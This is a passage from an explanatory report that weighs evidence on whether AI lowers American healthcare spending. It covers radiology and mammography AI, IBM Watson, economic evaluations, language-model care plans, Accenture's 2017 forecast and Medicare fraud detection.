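Hinton has since revised his forecast. He told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong on timing but not on direction. He now expects that within a few years radiologists working with AI will interpret most medical images, and that AI will make radiologists much more efficient. This forecast is more plausible, but it implies a much smaller saving than replacing radiologists entirely would. If radiologists become 25% more productive, a department with a fixed number of scans needs 20% fewer radiologists.

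### How much reading time current software saves

Whether AI saves reading time depends on the task. The clearest gains come from measurements that a radiologist would otherwise make by hand. At Mayo, a program that calculates kidney volume saves the radiologist Theodora Potretzke 15 to 30 minutes per examination, according to Lohr. Few scans need that measurement, though, so the average saving across the department must be far smaller.

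Detection software, the direct descendant of CAD, can also make radiologists slower, according to Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging. He says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that both detection and triage algorithms can have this effect because someone has to check which findings are real.

In 2025 most imaging AI still looked for one thing at a time, such as a lung lesion or a blood clot. By late 2026 software could examine a CT scan or a chest X-ray and draft the whole report for a radiologist to correct and sign. According to figures from the radiologist Nina Kottler, based on eight million reports, efficiency was 20% higher for CT scans with AI drafts and about 31% higher for X-rays (Hall, 2026, in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*).

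Hall doesn't explain how Kottler measured efficiency or whether the scans with drafts were as difficult as those without. If radiologists used the drafts more on simple cases, part of the gain would be due to the easier cases rather than the drafts, and even a sample of eight million wouldn't correct for that.

The drafts also seem to be accurate. Aidoc, an imaging AI company, had independent specialists review more than 20,000 reports without knowing which radiologists had worked from a draft by its First Read software. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the reviewers found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with the software and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. This is the vendor's own preliminary study and First Read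 is still investigational, but blinding the reviewers was a strength. The published results don't include reading times.

If Kottler's 20% is the increase in CT scans read per hour, a radiologist who used to read 50 in a shift would now read 60. Medicare pays the same price for each scan, so it would spend more and the practice would take in more.

Hospitals seem to be buying the software for this purpose. According to a market report by the data company MedScout, described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), the shortage of radiologists is pushing hospitals to buy AI to add capacity rather than to replace readers. The report also finds that reimbursement determines which imaging tools become widespread, as it did with CAD.

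Payers could capture some of the gain by cutting the price per reading. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded Rad AI, complained to Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiologists have to read more studies each year while "the reimbursement keeps going down." This isn't evidence that AI caused the cuts. Total spending can still rise if the number of scans grows faster than the price falls.

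### The Swedish MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI can reduce the work of reading scans comes from European breast screening, a setting very different from American radiology. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) explain in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* that European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each screening mammogram independently. Two readers catch more cancers than one, but many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to sustain double reading.

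Researchers had tried before to replace one of the two readers with CAD. A British trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one reader using CAD with two readers. They performed similarly, according to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*. CAD could therefore apparently replace a second reader in Britain, even though it did nothing useful for American clinics, where it assisted a lone reader.

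The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested deep learning in Sweden's public screening programme. It randomised 105,934 women (Blackstone 2026, *AI Reads First*) to either standard double reading or reading with AI support.

The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two radiologists read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could also see the software's findings. The same paper reports a test of Transpara on past Norwegian mammograms, in which the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. This sorting is sensible because it assigns a second reader to the scans where one is most useful.

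Reading workload fell by 44%. The arithmetic is simple. If two radiologists read a share *h* of the mammograms and one radiologist reads the rest, the programme needs 1 + *h* readings per woman instead of 2, so the workload falls by

$$\frac{2-(1+h)}{2}=\frac{1-h}{2}.$$

A 44% fall means that *h* is about 12%, if we ignore the meetings at which radiologists settle disagreements. The formula also shows that the saving can't exceed 50% as long as one person looks at every mammogram.

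The trial's first analysis, of 80,033 women, was a safety check. It found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. In the later results, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found without AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

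Detecting more cancers isn't automatically a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, are a better test, since many of them are cancers that the readers missed. They were 12% less frequent with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the trial's design could establish only that AI was no worse on this measure. Still, one radiologist with AI did at least as well for most women as two without it, which is the evidence needed before a programme drops half its second readings.

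An even larger trial now under way in the United Kingdom will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second reader altogether, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

### From fewer readings to lower costs

MASAI's 44% is a reduction in readings, and the money this saves depends on prices. If, to use invented prices, a reading costs $10 and the software costs $3 per woman, a programme does 1,120 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000. It saves $8,800 on reading and spends $3,000 on software, for a net saving of $5,800.

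A public screening programme keeps that gain because it both employs the readers and pays for the service. It earns no fee from the second reading, so it loses no income by dropping it. But where radiologists are scarce, they will probably spend the freed time on other patients, so the $5,800 may not be a cash saving.

The extra cancers could affect total costs far more than the readings. Blackstone puts the cost of care for an insured American woman in the two years after diagnosis at about $97,000 if doctors find the cancer at stage I or II, and $183,000 at stage IV. MASAI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If all of them would otherwise have been found at stage IV, finding them early would save about $120,000 per 1,000 women at those prices. If none would ever have caused harm, treating them would add about $136,000.

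Both extremes are unrealistic, and the true figure is probably between them, since many of these tumours would have been found a little later at a similar stage. But either figure is more than twenty times the $5,800 saved on reading. A proper cost analysis of AI screening therefore has to follow the women for years rather than only count radiologists' hours.

In American clinics, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader to remove. If these clinics copied the MASAI procedure exactly, their workload would rise by 12%, from 1,000 to 1,120 readings per 1,000 women, and they would also have to pay for the software. They might find more cancers, which could be well worth the money.

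To save money on reading mammograms, an American clinic would have to use AI in one of two other ways. It could let the software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, but then Medicare wouldn't pay for the reading. Or it could use the software to make each reading faster, which lowers the clinic's cost per mammogram but doesn't change what the payer is charged.

Some uses of AI in screening add scans. Hall describes research on women whose mammograms were negative but whom AI judged to be at high risk. Among those who had an additional magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, 4.8 per 1,000 later had a cancer that screening should have caught earlier, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 among those who did not. This large difference may justify the cost of the extra scans, but their immediate effect is to increase spending.

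Some American clinics also charge patients directly for an AI reading of their mammogram. If a clinic charged $40 and half of its 10,000 patients agreed, it would add $200,000 a year to total healthcare spending. Insurers' claims data would not show the increase, because the money doesn't pass through insurers. Diana Miglioretti, the senior author of the Lehman study, argued in 2015 that stronger evidence should come "before people are charged extra money" for new technologies. The evidence for deep learning is much better than it ever was for CAD, but most of it comes from programmes in which AI took over part of a second radiologist's work, whereas an American patient who pays the fee usually has only one radiologist.

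## Advice on diagnosis and treatment: from IBM Watson to language models

Software that advises on diagnosis and treatment can affect more of a patient's care than software that reads scans, including which tests the doctor orders, which drugs the patient takes and whether a specialist gets involved. Those decisions account for far more spending than reading scans does, so the software could save or waste more money, depending on the quality of its advice.

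### IBM Watson

IBM built Watson to answer questions in ordinary language, and in February 2011 it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* That September WellPoint, one of the largest American health insurers, agreed to use it in medicine. The companies said Watson would help doctors find the right treatment sooner and reduce waste. They mostly made this promise in general terms, without an annual dollar figure like RAND's.

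The reasoning was sensible, because when a cancer treatment doesn't work, the insurer usually has to pay for a second one. WellPoint paid the bills, so it would have kept the savings, at least until it next set its premiums. In 2013 it also introduced a Watson tool to speed up prior authorization.

Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained the best-known product, Watson for Oncology. The software took in a patient's details, such as the type and stage of the cancer and any earlier treatment. It sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid, with links to supporting research. Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz investigated the product for the medical news site STAT in 2017 and 2018. They found that the recommendations came largely from the hospital's doctors, who had trained the software partly on invented patients. IBM's publicity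 instead emphasized how much medical literature Watson could read.

IBM's main evidence was that Watson agreed with doctors. At an Indian hospital group, its advice matched the tumour board's choice in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. This agreement is reassuring about safety, but it leaves little room for savings because Watson can't reduce the cost of a treatment it doesn't change. STAT reported prices of $200 to $1,000 per patient. At $500 per patient, if Watson changed the treatment of the other 7%, each change would have to save more than $7,000 on average to cover the fee.

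MD Anderson, the University of Texas's cancer hospital in Houston, began a separate project with IBM in 2012. The planned "Oncology Expert Advisor" would read patients' records and suggest treatments, starting with leukaemia. The university system's auditors reported in 2016 that the hospital had paid outside companies $62.1 million, not counting its own staff's time. IBM received $39.2 million of that, under a contract that had started at $2.4 million. The hospital had tested the system but never used it to treat patients, and it had since moved to a new electronic health record system that the advisor didn't work with.

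The audit examined purchasing, and the auditors said they were not judging the software's scientific quality. So the $62.1 million shows how much a hospital can spend before any saving is possible, but not how much a finished system would have saved.

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. News reports put the price at more than $1 billion, and IBM had spent roughly $4 billion buying health-data companies. The sale consisted mostly of those companies' databases and software, so the loss doesn't measure the failure of the cancer product. Still, if Watson had been saving hospitals or insurers large sums, IBM would presumably have found it easier to sell to them.

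### What the economic studies measured

Later tools look much better in formal evaluations. *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 48 economic evaluations of AI tools that tailor decisions to individual patients, mostly by reading images or predicting risk. AI saved money in 26 of 46 comparisons of cost with health gained, and in another 15 it was good value but did not save money.

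The typical effect was small, though. The median saving was $26 per patient, and the median health gain was 0.006 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per patient, equivalent to about two days in full health.

Most of these savings were also calculated rather than measured. The 48 studies gave 50 sets of results, because one study covered three tools. Of these sets, 42 came from models and only eight came from trials in everyday practice or studies of a tool's actual impact. A typical model moves an imaginary group of patients between states such as "healthy," "ill" and "dead," with an assumed probability and cost for each move.

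A smaller review, *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025), found much the same. Of the 19 studies it covered, 15 relied on models. The other four were a conceptual paper, a comparison of eye-screening costs for 33 women, an add-on analysis of a colonoscopy trial, and a study of medication management in Medicaid. Only the Medicaid study followed a payer's patients beyond a single procedure or screening visit.

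That study reported savings of $14 million a year and a return of $12.40 for every dollar spent. It looked back over 21 months at 2,150 high-risk members of a Californian health plan, whose medicines pharmacists managed with the help of AI. A saving of about $6,500 per member a year would be remarkable for any programme. Because the study was not a randomised trial, part of the saving may reflect regression to the mean, to which high-risk members are especially prone.

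The source of the savings is clearer for colonoscopy. Doctors often remove every polyp they find and send it to a laboratory. If software can identify harmless small polyps during the procedure, the doctor can leave them in place, which saves the cost of removing and examining them. El Arab and Al Moosa report that this lowered the cost of the procedure by 18.9% in Japan, with estimated national savings of $149.2 million a year there and $85.2 million in the United States. Under fee-for-service, however, an American clinic earns less when it removes fewer polyps, so the clinic, which has to buy the software, may lose money by using it as intended.

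Both reviews found that evaluations often left out costs. Only 16 of the 50 sets of results in Zhang and colleagues' review included a detailed breakdown of the AI's cost. El Arab and Al Moosa found that many studies omitted the costs of the initial investment, connecting the software to existing systems, and maintenance. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 paper on AI in gastroenterology, adds staff training, cybersecurity, cloud computing and legal liability to the list.

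These omissions can matter when the median saving is $26 per patient. *The financial challenges of artificial intelligence integration in healthcare* (Akula and Rodriguez, 2026) gives rough prices of $10,000 for integration with an EHR, at least another $10,000 for connecting software, and at least $10,000 each time the model needs retraining. At these prices, a clinic with 300 eligible patients a year that retrains the model twice in five years would spend $40,000 on 1,500 patients, or about $27 each, which cancels the saving. For a hospital with 10,000 eligible patients a year, the same work would cost 80 cents per patient.

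Another common assumption is that people do what the software advises. Only six of the 50 sets of results allowed for clinicians or patients ignoring the advice. If following an alert saves $100 and doctors follow 40% of alerts, the average saving is $40 per alert, but the software costs the same as if they followed them all.

The choice of comparison matters as well. Zhang and colleagues calculated each tool's net monetary benefit, which is the money value of the health gained minus any extra cost:

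$$\text{net benefit} = (\text{value of a QALY} \times \text{QALYs gained}) - \text{extra cost}.$$

The median benefit was $212 per patient. In a regression, the benefit was $665 lower when a study compared AI with the best available alternative instead of usual care. Some of AI's apparent value may therefore come from improving on usual care, which a cheaper non-AI method might also do.

(El Arab and Al Moosa also worry that models with fixed performance overstate the benefits because AI improves as it learns. This seems backwards. If the software improves, a model that holds its accuracy constant will *understate* the benefit. The overstatement arises if accuracy falls when the software meets new patients or equipment.)

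Evidence from actual use would settle many of these questions, but it is scarce. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)*, a review from April 2026, notes that thousands of hospitals use more than 30 FDA-cleared AI tools for stroke, yet it found no published study that prospectively measured both their costs and health benefits. It does cite one favourable result, a net saving of $15,311 per participant over two years from AI-supported monitoring after a stroke. Patients may benefit from closer monitoring with or without AI, so it's unclear how much of that saving the AI produced.

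Clinical trials of AI are now fairly common. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, published in October 2026, reviewed 54 randomised trials, 40 of which reported a benefit on their main outcome. Some of those outcomes were intermediate, such as patient engagement. The review recommends that future trials explicitly evaluate implementation costs.

### Why a cost-effective tool can raise spending

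A tool is cost-effective if the health it produces is worth the extra money, but it is cost-saving only if total spending falls. Economists usually judge cost-effectiveness by dividing the extra cost by the extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and comparing the result with a threshold, which has been about £20,000 per QALY in the British National Health Service.

El Arab and Al Moosa describe a British model of software that identifies people at risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Screening those people cost between £4,847 and £5,544 per QALY. This is excellent value, but a programme that produced 1,000 QALYs would add about £5 million to the health service's spending. It would therefore be a mistake to cut the budget because the software is "highly cost-effective".

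Glaucoma screening in rural China is a similar example. In a 15-year model, AI screening of older people reduced blindness by a third and added about $435,000 to costs. That is $1,464 for each case of the disease it prevented, which most people would think worth paying.

Finding disease early sometimes pays for itself because early treatment is cheaper, as companies often argue, but it can also lead to treatment that does little good. Akula and Rodriguez cite Japan, which began screening infants for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, in 1985. The screening mostly found slow-growing tumours, survival did not improve, and many infants had surgery or chemotherapy with little benefit. Software that found such tumours more efficiently would have added to the harm.

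### Diabetic eye screening

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the back of the eye, is one of the most favourable uses of clinical AI. The disease can cause blindness, and treatment works better when the disease is found early. A specialist normally grades photographs of the eye. Autonomous software grades them without a doctor, so a clinic can run the test during an ordinary diabetes appointment. The FDA authorised the first such system in 2018.

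The task suits automation because the same narrow question comes up for every patient, every year or two, and specialists are expensive. In the 33-woman study from Norway, software cut the cost of screening from about $273 to $131 per patient and agreed almost perfectly with the specialists. Thirty-three patients are far too few to estimate how often the software makes mistakes, but the difference in price is plausible. In Singapore's national programme, the modelled saving was 14% to 19.5% per patient. The saving was larger when human graders checked the pictures that the software had flagged, because fewer false alarms then sent healthy people to a specialist.

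Whether AI screening saves money depends on what it replaces. In a model of screening in rural China, AI was cheaper and better than screening by ophthalmologists. Compared with no screening, it added to spending, at about $1,108 per QALY, because it provided a test that nobody had been getting. AI may also save nothing where specialists cost less. In Brazil, AI screening cost more than the usual method and produced similar health.

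Many places have a mixture of the two situations. Take an invented group of 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 600 see a specialist for a $150 eye examination and 400 skip it. A clinic then gives all 1,000 a $50 automated test and refers 100 of them to the specialist:

| | Before | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | $0 | $50,000 |
| Specialist examinations | $90,000 | $15,000 |
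| Treatment of newly found disease | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $90,000 | $115,000 |

Screening becomes $25,000 cheaper even though 400 more people get it. But if ten of those 400 need treatment at $5,000 each, the insurer's total spending rises by $25,000. If the treatment prevents blindness, it will recoup some of that money, perhaps decades later and perhaps for a different insurer. The programme is still good, and the vendor can truthfully advertise that it cut the cost of screening by more than a quarter.

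### What language models recommend

Unlike eye-screening software, which has a single task, a large language model can suggest any test, drug or referral, so its effect on spending depends on how much it suggests. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes the first systematic attempt to measure this effect, published in *NEJM AI* by Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues.

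Researchers gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 anonymised notes of American outpatient and emergency visits and asked for a care plan for each case. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that 20 of the systems were general-purpose models and that the notes came from MTSamples, a public collection. Separate language models extracted the orders from the AI plans and from the physicians' documented plans. The researchers then priced both sets of orders at 2026 Medicare rates.

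| Average per visit | Physicians | General-purpose AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 |
| The rest, apparently referrals | $26 | $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |

The AI systems' plans cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' plans. Their average cost per visit ranged from $209 for the least expensive system, more than double the physicians' figure, to $599 for the most expensive. The plans from systems built for medicine cost no less than those from general-purpose systems. According to Stanford Health Policy, the AI systems also recommended nearly twice as many new drugs, which the dollar totals don't seem to include.

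Much of the gap came from the visits, about two-thirds of all visits, at which the physician had ordered no tests. Depending on the system, the AI added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, often a standard set of blood tests such as a blood count, cholesterol and thyroid function. Telling the systems to be careful with money narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Aran warns of "defensive medicine at scale." Defensive medicine means tests that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from blame.

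The comparison has important limits. The physicians had examined the patients, and some may have known of recent test results that weren't in the note. They may also have ordered things they didn't write down. The cheaper plan is also not always the right one. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included orders that the physician had missed, according to TechTarget.

The main limitation is that nobody carried out the AI plans. Americans make roughly a billion visits to doctors' offices a year, so the extra $217 per visit would come to about $217 billion if doctors followed every suggestion. Like RAND's $81 billion, this is only a potential figure, because doctors might not order every test a chatbot suggests, such as a thyroid test.

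In an Israeli study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, however, six commercial language models recommended unnecessary tests in only 5.4% of cases, according to Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew article *Language models only rarely recommend unnecessary tests* (2026). The researchers wrote 225 clinical scenarios based on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against wasteful care. Some described patients who needed no test or treatment, while others added a detail that justified one. The models had the most trouble with questions on which doctors disagree, as Swan (2026) also reports in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*.

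Both results can be true, because a model may advise against a wasteful back scan and still suggest other unnecessary care. The Israeli scenarios dealt with well-known examples of waste, which very likely appeared in the models' training data. A request for a complete care plan leaves much more room to add items that no campaign has warned about, such as a cheap blood test.

The comparison also depends on which doctors are used. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested language models on real emergency cases of chest pain in a simulation where they had to order examinations before making a diagnosis. Four Chinese emergency physicians worked through the same cases, and their costs, at $613, were higher than any model's. The researchers attribute this to defensive medicine in China. Four doctors in an unfamiliar simulation are a weak benchmark, but the result makes it hard to claim that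 language models always order more than doctors, even though they order more than the American physicians who wrote those 200 notes.

The effect on spending will depend on which suggestions doctors accept. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, found that health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of patients after a language model commented on their plans. Nigerian health workers may defer to the software more than American physicians would. Even if American physicians changed their plans half as often, spending could rise or fall substantially. Finding out which would require a trial that randomises clinics and tracks their patients' bills.

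## Accenture's 2017 forecast of $150 billion a year by 2026

In June 2017 the consultancy Accenture forecast that AI could save American healthcare $150 billion a year by 2026. That year has arrived, so the forecast can now be checked. It comes from a short illustrated report, *Artificial Intelligence*, which divides the total among ten uses of AI. The last column below, which is not from Accenture, shows who would probably gain first, given how Americans pay for care.

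| Use of AI | Value in 2026, billions of dollars a year | Who would probably gain first |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-assisted surgery | 40 | Hospitals |
| Virtual nursing assistants | 20 | Payers |
| Administrative workflow | 18 | Providers |
| Fraud detection | 17 | Payers |
| Fewer dosage errors | 16 | Payers and hospitals |
| Connected machines | 14 | Unclear |
| Finding participants for clinical trials | 13 | Drug companies |
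| Preliminary diagnosis | 5 | Payers |
| Automated image diagnosis | 3 | Hospitals and radiology practices |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | Hospitals and insurers |

### How Accenture reached the total

The lines add up to $148 billion. Under its table, Accenture defines "value" as "estimated potential annual benefits" and notes that the surgery figure covers only orthopaedic operations. Accenture explains its method in a single paragraph at the back. It consulted experts, providers, payers and technologists, looked at market trends and recent clinical studies, and estimated what each use could achieve. It gives no formula, adoption rates or range, and doesn't estimate what spending would have been without AI. Critics could find the mistakes in RAND's 2005 forecast because RAND had published its assumptions, but to check Accenture's forecast they have to work backwards from the totals.

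Accenture also doesn't subtract the cost of AI from the $150 billion, though one of its headings is "AI thinks and pays for itself." It expected the market for health AI to grow by 40% a year, from about $600 million in 2014 to $6.6 billion in 2021. *Where Artificial Intelligence Will Pay Off Most in Health Care* (Leaf, 2017) repeats this forecast. If sales kept growing at that rate until 2026, they would reach about $35 billion a year. Subtracting that from the $150 billion leaves roughly $115 billion, before any spending on installation or training.

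Accenture also expected AI to meet 20% of the demand for care that would otherwise go unmet for lack of clinicians. This would help patients, but it conflicts with the forecast savings, because payroll doesn't shrink when clinicians spend the time AI frees on extra patients.

Accenture made its 2017 estimates "with current AI capabilities in mind." AI has become far more capable since then, so slow progress in AI can't explain a shortfall in savings.

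Some press reports changed the claim. Accenture wrote that AI "can potentially create" the savings, but the headline of ICT&health's *Accenture* (2017) was that AI "will lead to" them. Miliard's *Accenture* gave the forecast as $150 billion over ten years instead of $150 billion a year.

### Robot-assisted surgery

Orthopaedic robots mostly guide the surgeon rather than operate alone. In Accenture's example, from Mazor Robotics, software uses a CT scan to plan where implants should go, and a robotic arm then guides the surgeon's instruments. More accurate placement could mean fewer complications and faster recovery. Accenture quantifies only one outcome, a 21% shorter hospital stay, and cites "Accenture analysis" as its source.

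Shorter stays would save far less than $40 billion. If robots assisted in two million operations a year, roughly the number of American hip replacements, knee replacements and spinal fusions combined, each operation would have to save $20,000 to reach that total. If patients normally stay three days at $3,000 a day, a 21% shorter stay would save $1,890 per patient, or $3.8 billion a year.

The other $36 billion would have to come from other savings, such as fewer repeat operations. If a repeat operation costs $30,000, robots would have to prevent 1.2 million of them a year, which is possible only if more than half of all patients would otherwise have needed one. These costs are rough guesses, but even if both prices were twice as high, robots would have to prevent a second operation for more than a quarter of patients.

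If a hospital pays $1 million for the robot, keeps it for five years and uses it 200 times a year, it spends $1,000 per operation on it. That is more than half of the $1,890, and it doesn't include maintenance, disposable parts or the planning scan.

Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed sum for a joint replacement, however long the patient stays. A hospital that sends patients home sooner therefore keeps the savings until Medicare lowers the payment. Many joint replacements have become outpatient operations since 2017, which leaves little or no stay to shorten.

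Robots may still be worth having if patients recover better, and randomised trials are the way to find out. But it's hard to imagine a trial showing that orthopaedic robots save $40 billion a year. Without those savings, Accenture's total falls to $108 billion.

### Nurses' time and paperwork

Alongside its $20 billion estimate for virtual nursing assistants, Accenture claims that AI can save 20% of registered nurses' time by avoiding unnecessary visits. Its footnote for the 20% gives only the web address of Sensely, a company that sold such an assistant. Sensely's avatar, Molly, answered patients' questions at home and could send readings from their medical devices to clinicians. A vendor's website is even weaker evidence than a vendor case study, which at least describes a particular customer.

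The claim for administrative work is bolder. Accenture estimated that tools such as voice transcription save 17% of doctors' working time and 51% of nurses'. Together with the 20% from virtual assistants, nurses would get back 71% of their time. (If the second saving applies only to the hours left after the first, the figure is 61%, which is still extraordinary.)

The percentages don't match the dollar figures either. The United States had roughly three million registered nurses in 2017, earning about $70,000 each, or $210 billion altogether. Twenty percent of that is $42 billion, twice Accenture's figure for virtual nursing. Fifty-one percent is $107 billion, six times its figure for all administrative work, which also covers doctors' work. Accenture presumably reduced both amounts to allow for partial adoption. If so, it expected nursing avatars to spread about three times as widely as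 transcription software, though the reverse seems more likely.

AI scribes are the current version of the transcription idea. Pearson told Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) that administrative AI as a whole is clearly increasing spending, while clinical AI "could go either way."

A Medicare pilot called ACCESS may provide a fairer test of virtual nursing. It began in July 2026 with more than 150 organisations that manage chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Medicare pays them according to whether patients reach measurable goals, such as lower blood pressure. The upfront payments can be as low as $7.50 per patient per month, so the organisations have to rely heavily on software. Some of the biggest digital health companies have stayed out, possibly because they employ too many people to make money at that rate.

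At $90 a year, such a service would pay for itself if it prevented one $120 visit per patient each year. The digital diabetes programmes described earlier cost an average of $768 a year, so they would have to prevent more than six. ACCESS could therefore save money with modest results, as long as Medicare would otherwise have paid for the prevented visits.

### The smaller lines

Accenture forecast that reducing dosage errors would save $16 billion a year, more than three times the $4.5 billion a year that RAND had expected from electronic records. Inflation between 2005 and 2017 explains only a small part of the difference. Most hospitals had installed electronic records by 2017, so Accenture's savings would have to come from the errors that remained.

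Accenture doesn't explain what it means by "connected machines," but devices that send readings from patients' homes are an obvious example. Their effect on spending varies widely. According to Axios, the Peterson Health Technology Institute estimates that remote monitoring for diabetes adds around $2,000 a year per commercially insured user, while digital services for digestive conditions save nearly $1,900. At that rate, more than seven million people would have to use the digestive services to save $14 billion, even if nobody used the diabetes monitoring.

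Even if faster recruitment for clinical trials saved the full $13 billion, most of the savings would go to drug companies. Patients and insurers would benefit only if the companies then charged less, and premiums might not fall because companies tend to set prices by what buyers will pay rather than by what the trials cost.

The forecast saving from cybersecurity is smaller, at $2 billion a year. Accenture cites a cost of $355 for each health record exposed in a data breach, so saving that much means protecting about 5.6 million records a year. Diagnosis and image reading, which get much of the attention in debates about medical AI, make up only $8 billion of the total.

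### Medicare's Fraud Prevention System

Fraud detection is the easiest item in the forecast to check, because Congress required audits of one large system, Medicare's Fraud Prevention System. It's also a use where the payer buys the software and keeps the savings. The Small Business Jobs Act of 2010 provided $100 million to look for improper Medicare claims with predictive software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started the system in June 2011.

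The system searches claims in traditional, fee-for-service Medicare for unusual billing and sends leads to contractors, who investigate them. CMS can then suspend a provider's payments, expel it from Medicare or try to recover money already paid.

CMS reports "identified savings," which include all the suspicious money connected with these actions, whether or not it gets the money back. The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) certified a smaller amount, called adjusted savings, that CMS could reasonably expect to recover or avoid paying. The auditors could not verify the savings for the system's first year. The later figures were:

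| Period | Savings the auditors certified | Return per dollar, using identified savings | Return per dollar, using adjusted savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 to September 2013 | $54.2 million | $5.20 | $1.30 |
| 2014 | $133.2 million | $9.70 | $2.80 |
| 2015 | No certification required | About $11.50 | Not reported |

The first amount comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings*, and the second from its *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015). The 2015 return comes from CMS's *Fraud Prevention System Return on Investment Fourth Implementation Year*. By the time of that report, CMS was publishing only the identified savings.

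Much of the gap between the two measures comes from money that had already left Medicare. Over the second and third years, CMS identified $385.9 million in overpayments and suspected fraud to recover but expected to get back only $39.2 million, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes* (2019). In one case, CMS counted $1.8 million from a provider that had stopped receiving Medicare payments by the following month, and the contractor collecting the debt recovered nothing. In another, investigators applied a 65% error rate from an earlier, limited review to three years of a provider's bills, which gave about $630,000. A closer review reduced that to about $4,000, but CMS had already counted the full amount.

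Even the certified savings may be somewhat too high. Of the $133.2 million for 2014, $47.4 million came from investigations that were already under way when the system added a lead, and investigators might have saved some of that money without it. Cases the system started account for the other $85.8 million, or $1.83 for each dollar spent. CMS may also be unable to tell which of its fraud models produced the savings, according to auditors quoted in Health Data Management's *OIG*.

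A return of $1.83 is still good, and it goes to the payer. But the amounts are tiny next to Accenture's forecast of $17 billion. The system covers only traditional Medicare, but even if payers across the country could save ten times the certified 2014 amount, the total would be $1.3 billion, less than a tenth of the forecast.

More recent figures are much larger and harder to interpret. GAO's *Medicare* (2026), from Congress's auditors, reports a CMS estimate that all its actions against suspected fraudsters prevented $11.9 billion in payments over fiscal years 2022 to 2024, or about $4 billion a year. About $10.5 billion of that is a projection of what Medicare would otherwise have paid providers that CMS suspended or removed. Recovered overpayments came to $652 million and automatic denials to $132 million.

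Some of the projected savings are probably real. In 2023 and 2024, 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare more than $4 billion for urinary catheters that patients never received, and CMS says that suspending payments stopped over 99% of the money. However, someone would surely have noticed billing on that scale before Medicare had paid all of it, even without sophisticated software. Removing a supplier may also save less than the projection assumes, because fraudsters can come back under another name. GAO describes a man whose criminal record barred him from enrolling in Medicare but who ran five equipment suppliers as a silent partner.

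In August 2026, CMS (2026) announced that its Medicare fraud prevention had saved $42 billion in fiscal year 2025. This figure covers all of the agency's work against fraud, not just AI, and the announcement doesn't break it down. *Crushing Fraud*, the agency's report for calendar year 2025, lists $371 million collected after reviews of past payments and $5.7 billion on hold because of suspensions.

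Medicare alone has saved either two and a half times what Accenture forecast for the whole country or about 2% of it, depending on the number used. The right figure is presumably in between, since money that never left Medicare is a saving even though nobody collects it. CMS argued in 2015 that some benefits of the system are hard to quantify, which is fair, because the fraudsters it deters never appear in the data. But the auditors were right that decisions about the system should depend mainly on adjusted savings, and an adjusted version of the $42 billion would be far more informative.

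### American spending compared with the 2018 projection

Government actuaries projected 2026 spending eight months after Accenture's forecast, in CMS's *National Health Expenditure Projections 2017–26* (2018). Measured spending is available only through 2024, so the current 2026 figure, from KFF's *How Much is Health Spending Expected to Grow?* (2026), is also a projection.

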